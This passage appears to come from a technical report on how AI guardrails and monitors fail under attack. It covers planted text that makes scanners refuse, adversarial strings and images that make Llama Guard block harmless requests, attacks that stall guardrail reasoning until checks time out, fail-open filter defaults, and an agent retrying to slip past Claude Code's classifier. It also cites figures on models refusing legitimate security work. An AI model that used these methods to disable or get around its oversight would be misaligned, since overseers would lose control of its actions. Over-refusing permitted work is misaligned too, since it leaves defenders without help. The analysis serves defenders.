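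Defenders can also try to prevent the refusal. Cohen suggests clearly marking the file as data and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside it. This may help keep the model itself from refusing, but a separate guardrail that reads the whole input could still react to the weapons text.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis, which would have removed the planted text from both the PyPI malware and the GuardBreaker script. An attacker could respond by moving the text into an unused string, and a scanner can't safely delete strings because malware often hides its code in them. The removed comments are also worth checking separately because, as Cohen notes, text written to manipulate an analyser is already a reason to suspect the file.

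### Whether it has worked outside tests

None of these reports describes a scanner in regular use that approved a malicious package because a model refused to analyse it. People did install infected packages, but they may not have used an AI scanner. Tom's Hardware writes that the technique is not expected to be widely effective. JFrog's test makes it plausible that scanners built on some models would refuse. Whether a scanner then lets the malware through depends on how it handles a missing verdict, which outsiders usually can't see.

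A direct test would run the same malware through complete scanning products, with and without the planted text, and count how many copies each product approves. It should also include harmless packages with the same text, to separate the effect of the text from that of the malware. Incident reports can't replace such a test, because they only cover attacks that somebody caught. If a scanner recorded a refusal as "nothing found", its operator would have little reason to look at the package again.

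## Safeguards provoked into blocking harmless requests

Text attached to a harmless request can make a guardrail wrongly judge the request "unsafe", whereas the weapons text planted in malware can keep a scanner from giving any verdict. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested this way of blocking harmless requests on six models in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in 2024. In the strongest settings, strings of 30 to 40 characters made Meta's Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of ordinary requests.

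### Strings hidden in prompt templates

Many chat programs combine what the user types with a template stored in a file on the user's computer. If an attacker adds an adversarial string to that file, every request sent to the server includes the string, and the guardrail there rejects the request. The attacker might exploit a software flaw to edit the file, or publish a template for people to copy. Zhang, Xiong and Mao give the example of AnythingLLM, a framework for building chat applications that lets users edit their templates. A public database listed 46 vulnerabilities in AnythingLLM, most involving illegal access to files.

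Someone with that access could also crash the program, but an adversarial string is harder to notice because the user sees only refusals from a remote service.

The researchers searched for strings much as Geiping and colleagues did, but started with an openly harmful request, which the guardrail would flag anyway. They then repeatedly replaced and deleted tokens to minimise

average of −log P("unsafe" | request + string) + *a* × length² + *b* × similarity to the starting text

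over a sample of harmless requests. The first term keeps the guardrail answering "unsafe", and the other two make the string short and obscure. The sample covered maths, programming, logic and general questions. When the attackers had no copy of the model, they tried random changes and counted how many requests it rejected.

The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model blocked. Llama Guard is a separate classifier, while Vicuna and the GPT models are chatbots, so for them a "block" means that the model itself refused.

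| Model | Attacker's access | String at the end | String at the start | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Copy of the model | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Copy of the model | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Copy of the model | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | Copy of the model | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1 | 86.6 | 51.3 |
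| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to provoke into blocking harmless requests than the last. Banning special characters and a list of toxic words from the adversarial strings barely protected Llama Guard 3, which still blocked 97.6% of requests with a string at the end. The strings worked best on short requests.

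Adversarial strings developed on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of harmless requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning models are less affected by meaningless text. That explanation is doubtful, because GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model.

They also tampered with the GPT models' training. After fine-tuning on 20 examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests that contained an innocuous trigger sentence, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

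Two existing defences against the strings did more harm than good. One randomly alters the input, and the other adds text optimised to counteract the attack. The strings still succeeded at least 40% of the time. On normal traffic, the added text and one version of the random method each reduced the share of harmful requests caught to below 30% and raised the false positive rate above 10%. If 10 of 100,000 requests were harmful, a monitor using either of these defences would catch fewer than three and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

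### Newer attacks through images and documents

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies have mostly extended the attack to other kinds of input.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) hid the trigger in photographs. In their scenario, an attacker such as a competing company posts slightly altered pictures of pets or landscapes online. Anyone who uploads one to a service that uses the targeted guardrail has their request rejected. This attack needs a copy of the guardrail but no access to the user's computer. The alteration makes the guardrail's internal representation of the photo resemble its representations of many unsafe images. Imitating a single unsafe image worked less well, because the result depended more on what the user asked.

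The researchers tested four guardrails on 200 photos, each with ten realistic requests. With changes to the photos of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, the guardrails flagged 76–86% of the requests, compared with at most 0.4% for the original photos. The attacker could also choose which type of harm the guardrail reported, and in one test Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 81% of the requests as violent crime. With smaller changes to the photos, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success from 78% to 71%, and smoothing to 61%.

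Photos made to trigger one guardrail triggered the others less than 4% of the time. An operator could therefore block only items that two different guardrails both flag, but an attacker would then need to fool only one of them to get a harmful item through.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, attacked assistants that look up documents before answering. They planted texts that combined a question users might ask with a request for something forbidden. The assistant retrieved the text and refused to answer. With one text per question and no knowledge of how the system searched for documents, the attack blocked 65–97% of the targeted questions in one dataset and 25–69% in two others. The eight models tested are now old. The refusals came from the assistants themselves, but a monitor that reads the same documents might react similarly.

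Attackers can sometimes stop an agent without causing a false alarm. *FocusAgent* (2025) discusses a check that detected planted instructions well but ended the web agent's task each time it did. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent can therefore plant something obvious. FocusAgent instead tries to remove the planted text and let the agent continue.

Ordinary alarming words have a weaker effect on recent guardrails. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), four guardrails flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts that contained up to three words typical of attacks. A fifth, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. These prompts came from a fixed test set, so the low rates don't show that the guardrails would withstand a string optimised against them.

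### Verdicts that no longer depend on the content

Under this attack, a monitor's verdicts carry almost no information about whether a request is harmful, even though they are well-formed and often include the rule that the request supposedly broke. If a monitor normally blocks 90% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones, a block multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.90 / 0.004 = 225. With the strongest general-purpose string, Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.8% of harmless requests. Even if it also blocked every harmful request, a block would multiply those odds by only 1 / 0.988, or about 1.01.

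Tests that use only harmful items can't detect whether a guardrail blocks harmless requests, because one that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that on Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests.

An attacker usually reaches only part of the traffic. Suppose the normal false positive rate is *f*, and a share *s* of harmless requests carries a string that causes a block with probability *q*. The overall false positive rate is then

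*f* + *s*(*q* − *f*).

With *f* = 0.4% and *q* = 98.8%, the attacker needs to reach about 8.2% of harmless requests to raise the overall false-alarm rate to 8.5%. Reaching 1% of them would more than triple the number of false alarms.

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful items are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 items are harmful and the monitor catches nine of them. The number of false alarms is 99,990 times the false positive rate. Claude Code's two-stage classifier had a rate of 0.4%. For comparison, the table includes average rates for versions of the guardrail *PGuard* (2026), which blocked 3.69–5.05% of real harmless text queries but only 0.11–0.60% of harmless requests with images.

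| False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 400 | 9 | 44 |
| 3.69% (lowest PGuard average) | 3,690 | 9 | 410 |
| 5.05% (highest PGuard average) | 5,050 | 9 | 561 |
| 8.5% | 8,500 | 9 | 944 |

If a person takes two minutes to check each alarm, the first row requires about 14 hours of work and the last about 280.

False alarms also accumulate over an agent's task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. On harmless output from the agents' tools, false positive rates ranged from zero to 93%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, so if false alarms were independent, the share of tasks with at least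 one would be

1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5 = 71%.

The measured share was 69.1%. No attacker had caused these alarms, but they would still have prevented the agent from finishing most of its tasks.

### Alert fatigue

An operator with too many alarms can raise the threshold for blocking, exempt some traffic or switch the monitor off. Raising the threshold can make a detector miss most attacks. In Liu's results, PIGuard, another of the detectors, flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs at its default setting, including a message that only confirmed a password change. At a threshold that lowered its false positive rate to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the injections. Horizon-Labs, a better detector, caught 82.2% at the same false positive rate.

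Raising the threshold might not much reduce the false alarms that optimised strings cause. The search for these strings pushes the scores of harmless requests as high as it can, so harmful requests with moderate scores could fall below the new threshold before the harmless ones do.

If an operator exempts every request that contains a known string, an attacker can add the string to a harmful request and avoid the check. Removing the string and checking the rest of the request would be safer.

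The evidence that people stop heeding AI oversight comes mainly from permission prompts rather than attacks, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Hyrax also reports that the testers' block rate fell over a session while the classifier's stayed flat, and that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of permission prompts. People may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them, but plans may also contain more to object to.

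Anthropic describes two ways users avoid "approval fatigue". Some use a setting that disables every permission prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Others run the agent in a sandbox.

The evidence on deliberately induced false alarms so far consists of warnings. Shi and colleagues expect that frustrated users may disable safety mechanisms. Hackread's *EchoGram Flaw Bypasses Guardrails in Major LLMs* describes a technique from the security company HiddenLayer that can change a guardrail's verdict in either direction. HiddenLayer's researchers warn that a flood of false alarms could make security teams lose trust in the guardrail. Neither warning is based on a documented case of an attack leading an operator to switch off a guardrail.

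### When a wrongful block is the smaller harm

A wrongly blocked user may lose only a few minutes, while a missed attack can destroy data or leak passwords. This is a good reason to tolerate some false alarms. If the monitor blocks everything it flags, it is worth using when

cost of a missed attack / cost of a wrongful block > false alarms / true alarms.

In the example above, blocking is worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least 44 times as much harm as a wrongful block when the false positive rate is 0.4%, and 944 times as much when it is 8.5%. If a missed attack on a coding agent could delete a company's database and a wrongful block causes only a short delay, the difference in harm could easily exceed the higher ratio. It might not for a chatbot if most of the "harmful" answers it could give repeat information anyone can look up.

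Wrongful blocks also do more harm when the blocked work is urgent or protects people. Zhang, Xiong and Mao mention healthcare and finance. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that language models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests for help making systems more secure, and 34.3% of those for help analysing malware. Explaining that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. Attackers who use models without safeguards don't face wrongful refusals, so each one puts defenders at a disadvantage.

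The comparison also depends on the monitor staying on. If the operator switches it off because of the false alarms, the nine harmful items it would have caught also get through.

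## An agent's safety check that runs out of time

When a safety check runs past its time limit, the software has to handle the agent's action without a verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two simplest rules, allowing the action and blocking it, on a web agent under attack. The attack used text in the agent's surroundings to prolong the guardrail's reasoning, so many checks didn't finish in time.

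### Ten shopping tasks and two timeout rules

The researchers built a small online shop and gave the agent ten tasks, such as searching for a product or checking out. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ran the agent. Before each action, a guardrail called WebGuard read the page and the proposed action and rated the risk, with no memory of earlier checks.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Delay per step | Timeouts |
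|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 0 |
| Attack, no timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 5 |
| Attack, 30-second timeout, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 17 |
| Attack, 30-second timeout, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 34 |

Under the "allow" rule, 17 actions ran unchecked. Ten were in the checkout task, which took 11 steps and ended with the agent entering payment details and submitting the order. The task was to check out, so no harmful action got through here, but the guardrail wouldn't have stopped a harmful one.

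Under the "block" rule, no timeout let an action run, but timeouts blocked 34 of 55 actions. At 30 seconds each, those timeouts alone add up to 17 minutes of waiting. The agent probably retried the same pages and met the same delay, which would help explain why this rule produced twice as many timeouts.

The paper doesn't explain why the average delay under the "block" rule is longer than the 30-second limit, or why five timeouts appear in the condition that had no timeout. The delay may be longer because a step included more than one check, and the timeouts may have come from a separate limit in some other part of the software.

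Ten tasks are too few to compare the success rates closely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent did slightly better under "allow" than with no attack because timeouts bypassed some of the guardrail's false alarms, but the difference is only one task. Even the gap between six successes and three could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time in two independent sets of ten tasks if the two rules had no effect on success.

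The increase in delay is much clearer, although much of the extra computation came from one task. Without a timeout, the guardrail used 168,045 tokens on the checkout task, more than half of its total for all ten tasks.

### Results on other guardrails

In separate tests on eight models, the attack made the guardrail's reasoning 13 to 63 times as long, measured in characters. Zhou and colleagues had developed the attack text on one of those models, so only the results from the other seven are evidence that the effect transfers.

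The researchers also tried six earlier methods on one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, including Engorgio, OverThink and RECUR. These made its reasoning only 1.11 to 1.20 times as long as normal, compared with 27.7 times for the new attack. Most of the earlier methods try to draw a model into unrelated work, but the guardrail stayed on its own task. Two of the six had no available code, and the researchers could only partly reproduce them.

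Several of the target models are old, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which both date from 2024. The comparison with earlier methods used only Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o mini seems to have been the guardrail in the shopping test, because a table comparing three models lists the same 27.6-fold delay for it. The delay in that table was only 6.89-fold for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.83-fold for Qwen3.5-9B, so the shopping results appear to come from the most affected of the three.

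Zhou and colleagues argue that a more capable guardrail would reason for even longer under attack, but the evidence is mixed. *SkillBloat* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents, not guardrails, in which token use rose less with the stronger model of each pair. It rose 10.1-fold with GPT-5.4 Mini and 6.0-fold with GPT-5.5.

Small delays also add up, because the guardrail checks every action. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose own model rates the risk of each action, a check normally takes about 9 seconds. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the strongest version of the attack would raise the checking time for a 15-action task from 2.3 minutes to 59 minutes. The attack also made the model rate some harmless actions as high-risk.

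### Token budgets that cut off the verdict

An operator can limit the safety check's tokens instead of its time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends a hard cap rather than a request in the prompt, because asking the tested models for a certain amount of reasoning did not control how much they produced. But a hard cap can also stop the check before it gives a verdict.

ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer, runs three checks on each action. Each check consists of a short analysis followed by "safe" or "unsafe". If the budget runs out before the answer, the parser returns "unsafe" and the system blocks the action, whereas a default of "safe" would let the action run.

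Programmers can set the opposite default by accident. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' stored memories, reports that its early code treated a failed verdict as "benign" or "trust". In one set of runs, 2 of 320 verdicts were such defaults, after 149 rate-limit and server errors. An attacker who can cause failures could raise that share.

ShieldAgent itself was hard to slow down. Its training led it to answer in about 170 tokens per check, and Zhou and colleagues concede that this brevity helps it resist hostile text. To raise the total for three checks from 504 to 9,284 tokens, and the time from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds, they also had to force the model to continue past its normal stopping point. An attacker who can only write text that the agent reads can't do that. The result supports training guardrails to be brief.

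A guardrail that returns only a label needs very few output tokens. *RePolicy* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 with an output limit of 16 tokens and WildGuard, another open guardrail, with a limit of 32. At 50 tokens a second, generating 16 tokens takes about a third of a second.

Zhou and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a delay has actually let harmful content through. When they describe their test with several cooperating agents, they call this a "plausible consequence" of designs that fail open. Later, when discussing defences, they write that the guardrail in the same test used up its budget and passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. They don't say what the content was or how often it got through.

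### Queues at a shared guardrail

A slow check can also delay agents that never encountered the hostile text. In one test, a supervising agent gave work to four others, which took turns using one guardrail. One affected agent occupied the guardrail for more than 12 minutes. The others waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%.

A simple example shows how few slow checks it takes. Suppose a guardrail handles one check at a time and each takes 2 seconds, so it can handle 1,800 an hour. If 2% of checks take 60 seconds instead, the mean becomes

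0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 60 = 3.16 seconds,

and capacity falls to 3,600 / 3.16, or about 1,139 checks an hour.

Waiting times grow much faster than the mean. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) uses a standard formula for a server that handles randomly arriving requests one at a time:

mean wait = λ × mean of *S*² / (2 × (1 − λ × mean of *S*)),

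where λ is the number of arrivals per second and *S* is the time each one takes. Because the formula squares *S*, a few very long checks dominate the result. With 900 checks an hour, λ is 0.25, and the mean wait rises from 1 second to 45 even though the guardrail still has spare capacity.

A time limit reduces the wait considerably, as the table shows for the same 900 checks an hour.

| Situation | Mean time per check | Capacity per hour | Mean wait |
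|---|---|---|---|
| No slow checks | 2.00 s | 1,800 | 1.0 s |
| 2% slow, no limit | 3.16 s | 1,139 | 45.2 s |
| 2% slow, 30-second limit | 2.56 s | 1,406 | 7.6 s |
| 2% slow, 10-second limit | 2.16 s | 1,667 | 1.6 s |

These gains depend on whether the software cancels the model's work when the limit passes, and on when it starts the timer. Without cancellation, the model may go on generating an answer that nobody will read. If the timer starts when a request joins the queue, a harmless check stuck behind slow ones can time out before the model begins it. One agent's hostile web page could then cause another agent's action to run unchecked, or to fail.

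The example exaggerates the problem for large services, which work on many requests at once. According to *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026), continuous batching lets new requests join as others finish, so a long request doesn't hold up a whole batch. Requests waiting to join can still get stuck. In Miao and colleagues' simulation of the Chatter Attack, the service slowed by only about a quarter. The example better fits a small guardrail on a single machine. *Clairvoyant* (2026) measured a model running this way on an Apple M1 computer, where short requests took about 2 seconds and long ones about 30.

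### Whether every fixed timeout loses

Zhou and colleagues conclude that with any fixed timeout, "the attacker wins regardless of which failure mode the defender chooses." This is true if the attacker is content with any kind of damage, but one who wants the agent to send money somewhere gains nothing if the payment is blocked.

Disrupting the agent may not benefit the attacker much either. Someone who controls a shop's website can already prevent purchases there by breaking the checkout page. Blocking does more harm when the hostile text stops work that the attacker couldn't otherwise disrupt, such as the tasks of other agents that share the guardrail.

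A system also doesn't have to apply the same rule to every action. As with false alarms, the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 1% of timed-out actions are harmful, blocking is better only when a harmful action does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block. An unauthorised payment could easily be that harmful, but opening another product page probably wouldn't be. A system could therefore block payments after a timeout and allow searches. Zhou and colleagues applied one rule to all actions, so their experiment doesn't show how well a mixed rule would work.

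The length of the limit matters too. The 30-second limit was 23 times the normal delay. A 5-second limit would have cut the total wait for 34 timeouts from 17 minutes to less than 3, though it might also have caused more timeouts. *OTora* (2026), which studies similar attacks on agents themselves, warns that tight limits produce false positives and loose ones let an attacker waste resources slowly. An attacker who kept every check at 29 seconds would add about seven minutes to a 15-step task without triggering the 30-second limit, and the guardrail would still give a verdict on each step.

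Repeated timeouts are themselves a useful warning. The safety check never timed out on the clean site, but it timed out ten times in the 11 steps of the checkout task under the "allow" rule. Stopping the agent after three timeouts in a row, much as Claude Code stops after three blocks, would have halted it by the sixth step, probably before it submitted the order.

Detecting the attack earlier is harder. A standard filter for planted instructions rated the hostile text less than 0.1% likely to be an attack. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reports more success with a second model that checks the first one's reasoning for loops and loss of direction. In the paper's worst reported case, adding the second model reduced the amplification from 16.85 to 4.69.

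### Holding the action for a person or a cheaper check

A third option, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test, is to hold the action until something else has checked it. This delays harmless work but doesn't necessarily make it fail, and no action runs unchecked.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes having a person give that verdict when a monitor returns "unknown". The system would send the case to a reviewer and state what evidence is missing, instead of silently blocking it. After a timeout, it could show the reviewer the proposed action and explain that the check didn't finish. This is a suggestion for future designs that the study didn't measure.

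However, people are unreliable reviewers, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. A reviewer might look more closely at a rare request with an explanation than at a routine prompt, but such requests would not be rare during an attack. The shopping test produced 34 timeouts in ten tasks.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what a growing workload might do. The simulated reviewer catches every harmful action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then becomes less reliable:

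reliability at review *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)) for *n* > *C*.

With *C* = 25, the reviewer would have an 82% chance of catching a harmful action on its 34th review, but only a 20% chance from the 65th review on. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the harmful ones got through. That share was lowest, at 42%, when the system sent 64% of actions.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, but the attack failed when it sent 26%. Someone who can cause timeouts could flood a reviewer in the same way. Turan chose the simulated reviewer's fatigue curve without fitting it to real people, so the percentages aren't predictions, but they show why holding actions for human review also needs a limit.

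*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. Once the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Extra actions then wait instead of going to a reviewer who is too tired to read them.

An automated check that takes less compute would relieve the reviewer. It could return a single label, like the first stage of Claude Code's classifier, so hostile text couldn't prolong its answer. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast guardrail that the ride-hailing company Uber uses in production. The guardrail's median response time was 95 milliseconds. In tests, it approved 99–100% of harmless requests but also 15% of generic attacks. A slower model, with a median response time of 150 milliseconds, approved 7% of the attacks.

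A fallback check that misses 15% of attacks is much better than allowing every action after a timeout. The real miss rate could be higher, because Uber's tests didn't cover hostile text in web pages or documents. An attacker could also trigger the fallback on purpose, as with refusals. So the system could accept the fallback check's approval only for actions that are easy to undo, and hold payments and deletions for a person to review. If 30 of the 34 timed-out actions in the shopping test had been searches and page views, the reviewer would have had only four to read.

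## What commercial filters do when no verdict arrives

Zhou and colleagues chose the timeout rules in their shopping test for the experiment. In a commercial filter, the vendor sets a default rule, which applies unless the customer changes it. Microsoft and Google let unchecked text through by default. Anthropic's coding agent blocks unchecked actions, and so do several gateways, which are programs that sit between applications and the models they call.

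### Azure's success code for an unfiltered reply

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, runs prompts and replies through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists what the customer's software receives for each filtering outcome. The main signals are the HTTP status code, which shows whether the web request succeeded, and the "finish reason", which shows why the reply ended.

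| What happened | Status code | Finish reason | Other sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply passed the filter | 200 (success) | "stop" or "length" | None |
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 (error) | None | An error code |
| The filter blocked the reply | 200 | "content_filter" | The text is usually missing |
| The filter was down or too slow | 200 | "length" in Microsoft's example | An error object in the filter results |

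In the last case, the customer receives the whole reply, unfiltered. A finish reason of "length" means that the reply reached its length limit, whether or not it was filtered. The only sign that the reply was not filtered is the error object, which contains the message "The contents are not filtered".

Suppose a developer writes a program that reports an error for any status code other than 200, hides the reply if the finish reason is "content_filter", and otherwise displays the text. It handles the first three cases correctly, but in the fourth it displays an unchecked reply as if the filter had approved it. The system has failed open, and it has done so silently for the program's users, even though Azure sent a record of the failure.

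Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object. Every customer's program therefore has to do this correctly, and any software in between that drops unfamiliar fields would remove the only sign that no verdict arrived.

An operator who watches error rates could mistake a filter outage for an improvement. A working filter produces a 400 error for each prompt it blocks, and those errors presumably stop if the filter goes down.

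A program that does read the field can hold the reply or run its own check. Streaming makes this harder because the service sends each part of a reply as it becomes ready, so the user may already have read some of it.

It isn't clear whether an attacker could cause this failure. Microsoft's filters are classifiers that return severity levels, so hostile text can't trigger long reasoning. Very long inputs or heavy traffic might still make them exceed their time limit, which Microsoft doesn't state.

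Letting replies through when no verdict arrives is much riskier if an attacker can make the filter fail. Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful replies and is unavailable at random for 0.1% of requests. The share of harmful replies that get through rises only from 10% to 10.09%. If an attacker could make the filter time out on half of their own requests, their share would rise to 55%.

Microsoft gives no reason for the default, but availability is the likeliest one. If the model and the filter each work 99.9% of the time and every request needs both, the service works about

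0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8%

of the time, so making the filter compulsory would double the number of failed requests. For a chatbot whose replies are nearly all harmless, that may well be a reasonable trade.

Letting content through unchecked is harder to defend for agents. Microsoft's *guardrails overview* describes a preview feature that applies the same family of classifiers to the commands an agent sends to its tools and to the results. The overview doesn't specify what happens when one of these checks can't run. If the old default applies, the agent would carry out an unchecked action, which may be impossible to undo.

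### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode is less likely to end up without a verdict, because its classifier reasons only about commands that its one-token first stage has flagged. Anthropic measured both stages using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier.

| | Harmless commands blocked (10,000 real commands) | Harmful actions missed (52 real cases) | Harmful actions missed (1,000 synthetic data thefts) |
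|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt. The reasoning stage then reverses about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the real harmful actions and 4% of the synthetic ones that the first stage caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

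The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate from 9% to 30%. The synthetic set gives a more precise figure, but for attacks that Anthropic generated. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and reports that its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7%.

Using two stages saves a lot of output. If the reasoning takes 500 tokens, a harmless command requires on average

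1 + 0.085 × 500 = 43.5

tokens, compared with 500 for a classifier that always reasons. The second stage also reads the same text as the first, apart from the final instruction, so the server can reuse nearly all of its earlier reading work.

This saving is much smaller for harmful actions. The first stage flagged 98% of the synthetic data thefts, so nearly all of them went on to the reasoning stage, the stage an attacker could slow down. But if the reasoning times out, the action stays blocked.

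### What the classifier doesn't read

The guardrail in Zhou and colleagues' test read the shop's web page, which contained the hostile text. Auto mode's classifier never receives web pages or command output, so text planted in either can't slow it.

The classifier doesn't see command output or the agent's own messages, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepted this limitation, partly because adding the output and messages made the classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

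Some outside text can still reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a project file with standing instructions for the agent. A downloaded project may include a hostile version of this file. The documentation's statement that command output is removed covers only requests that Claude Code sends to the classifier. In many newer sessions, Anthropic's server instead reviews the actions as part of the agent's ordinary model requests.

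A separate probe reads the web pages and command output, and warns the agent when the text looks like an attack. A probe that can only add warnings tends to fail open. If this one returned nothing, the agent would presumably continue without a warning, unless the software added one for the missing result.

### Three blocks in a row

Auto mode switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. It also lets a user rescue a task from repeated false alarms. But anyone who can provoke three blocks in a row can hand the decision to a person, and in Anthropic's experiment people approved 86% of dangerous commands. People might be more careful with a prompt that appears only after several blocks.

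When no user was present, the original version ended the program at this point. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described a different rule, under which the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Too many false alarms no longer end an overnight job, but the agent can also keep trying to get past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 16% of the time, and at least one of twenty 69% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because the classifier will usually judge similar commands alike, so real attempts aren't independent.

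### Whether auto mode blocks or asks

Secondary accounts disagree about what happens when auto mode's classifier returns no verdict. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* says both that the software always blocks and that asking the user to confirm is preferred to blocking. Anthropic's current error-message reference distinguishes several cases.

| Why there is no verdict | With a user present | With no user present |
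|---|---|---|
| The classifier is unavailable or times out | The action doesn't run, and the agent usually retries | The same |
| The answer is unreadable | Claude Code blocks the action | The same |
| Another safety check refuses the classifier's request | Claude Code denies the action and tells the agent not to retry | The same, and the run continues |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier | Claude Code asks the user | The action doesn't run, and the run continues |
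| Anthropic's server returns no verdict | Claude Code denies the action, and stops the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row | The same, except that the whole run ends after ten |

Auto mode therefore blocks the action after a timeout or an unreadable answer. It asks the user only after repeated blocks, or when the conversation is too long and the software can't shorten it automatically. It never runs an unreviewed action without a person's approval.

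These rules have changed quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Error reference* said that an unattended run would end if the conversation became too long for the classifier, because the conversation could only get longer. Later versions of the software can summarise the conversation and continue the run.

When Claude Code sends the conversation to the classifier, text in it can set off a safety filter that refuses the request, much like the trick in the PyPI malware. Retrying doesn't help because the text is still there. Anthropic advises starting a new conversation or approving actions by hand. An attacker who got such text into the session could stop auto mode from approving any action that needs review, but couldn't make it approve one.

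Until version 2.1.225, Claude Code counted these refusals as ordinary blocks and gave the agent the same message. It now tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe. For timeouts and other outages, the message also gives the cause when Claude Code can determine it.

The user gets less information than the agent. For most missing verdicts, an interactive session shows only a dim one-line message that the check had no usable answer. An unreadable answer or a refusal triggers no notification, and the action doesn't appear in the list of recently blocked actions. A user might therefore notice only that the agent is taking longer or doing the task in an odd way.

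Auto mode is more lenient with work that is already done. If the classifier is unavailable when a second agent hands back its results, Claude Code still delivers them, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

### One filter with opposite defaults

Google's Model Armor screens prompts and replies for Google Cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that under certain conditions the platform skips the screening and continues with the request. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, says this happens when Model Armor is unavailable or unreachable, or has certain internal errors.

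By contrast, a request fails if the template that defines the screening rules doesn't exist in the region handling the request. The developer will probably notice this configuration mistake the first time it happens, whereas an outage can pass unnoticed. Promptfoo warns that a successful response without a block signal doesn't prove that the screening ran, and advises operators to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean ones.

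The same filter fails closed when it runs through LiteLLM, a gateway that gives applications a common interface to many models. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, requests fail by default after a Model Armor error. A company that switched between the two integrations would change what happens during an outage, even if it kept the same filter, rules and model.

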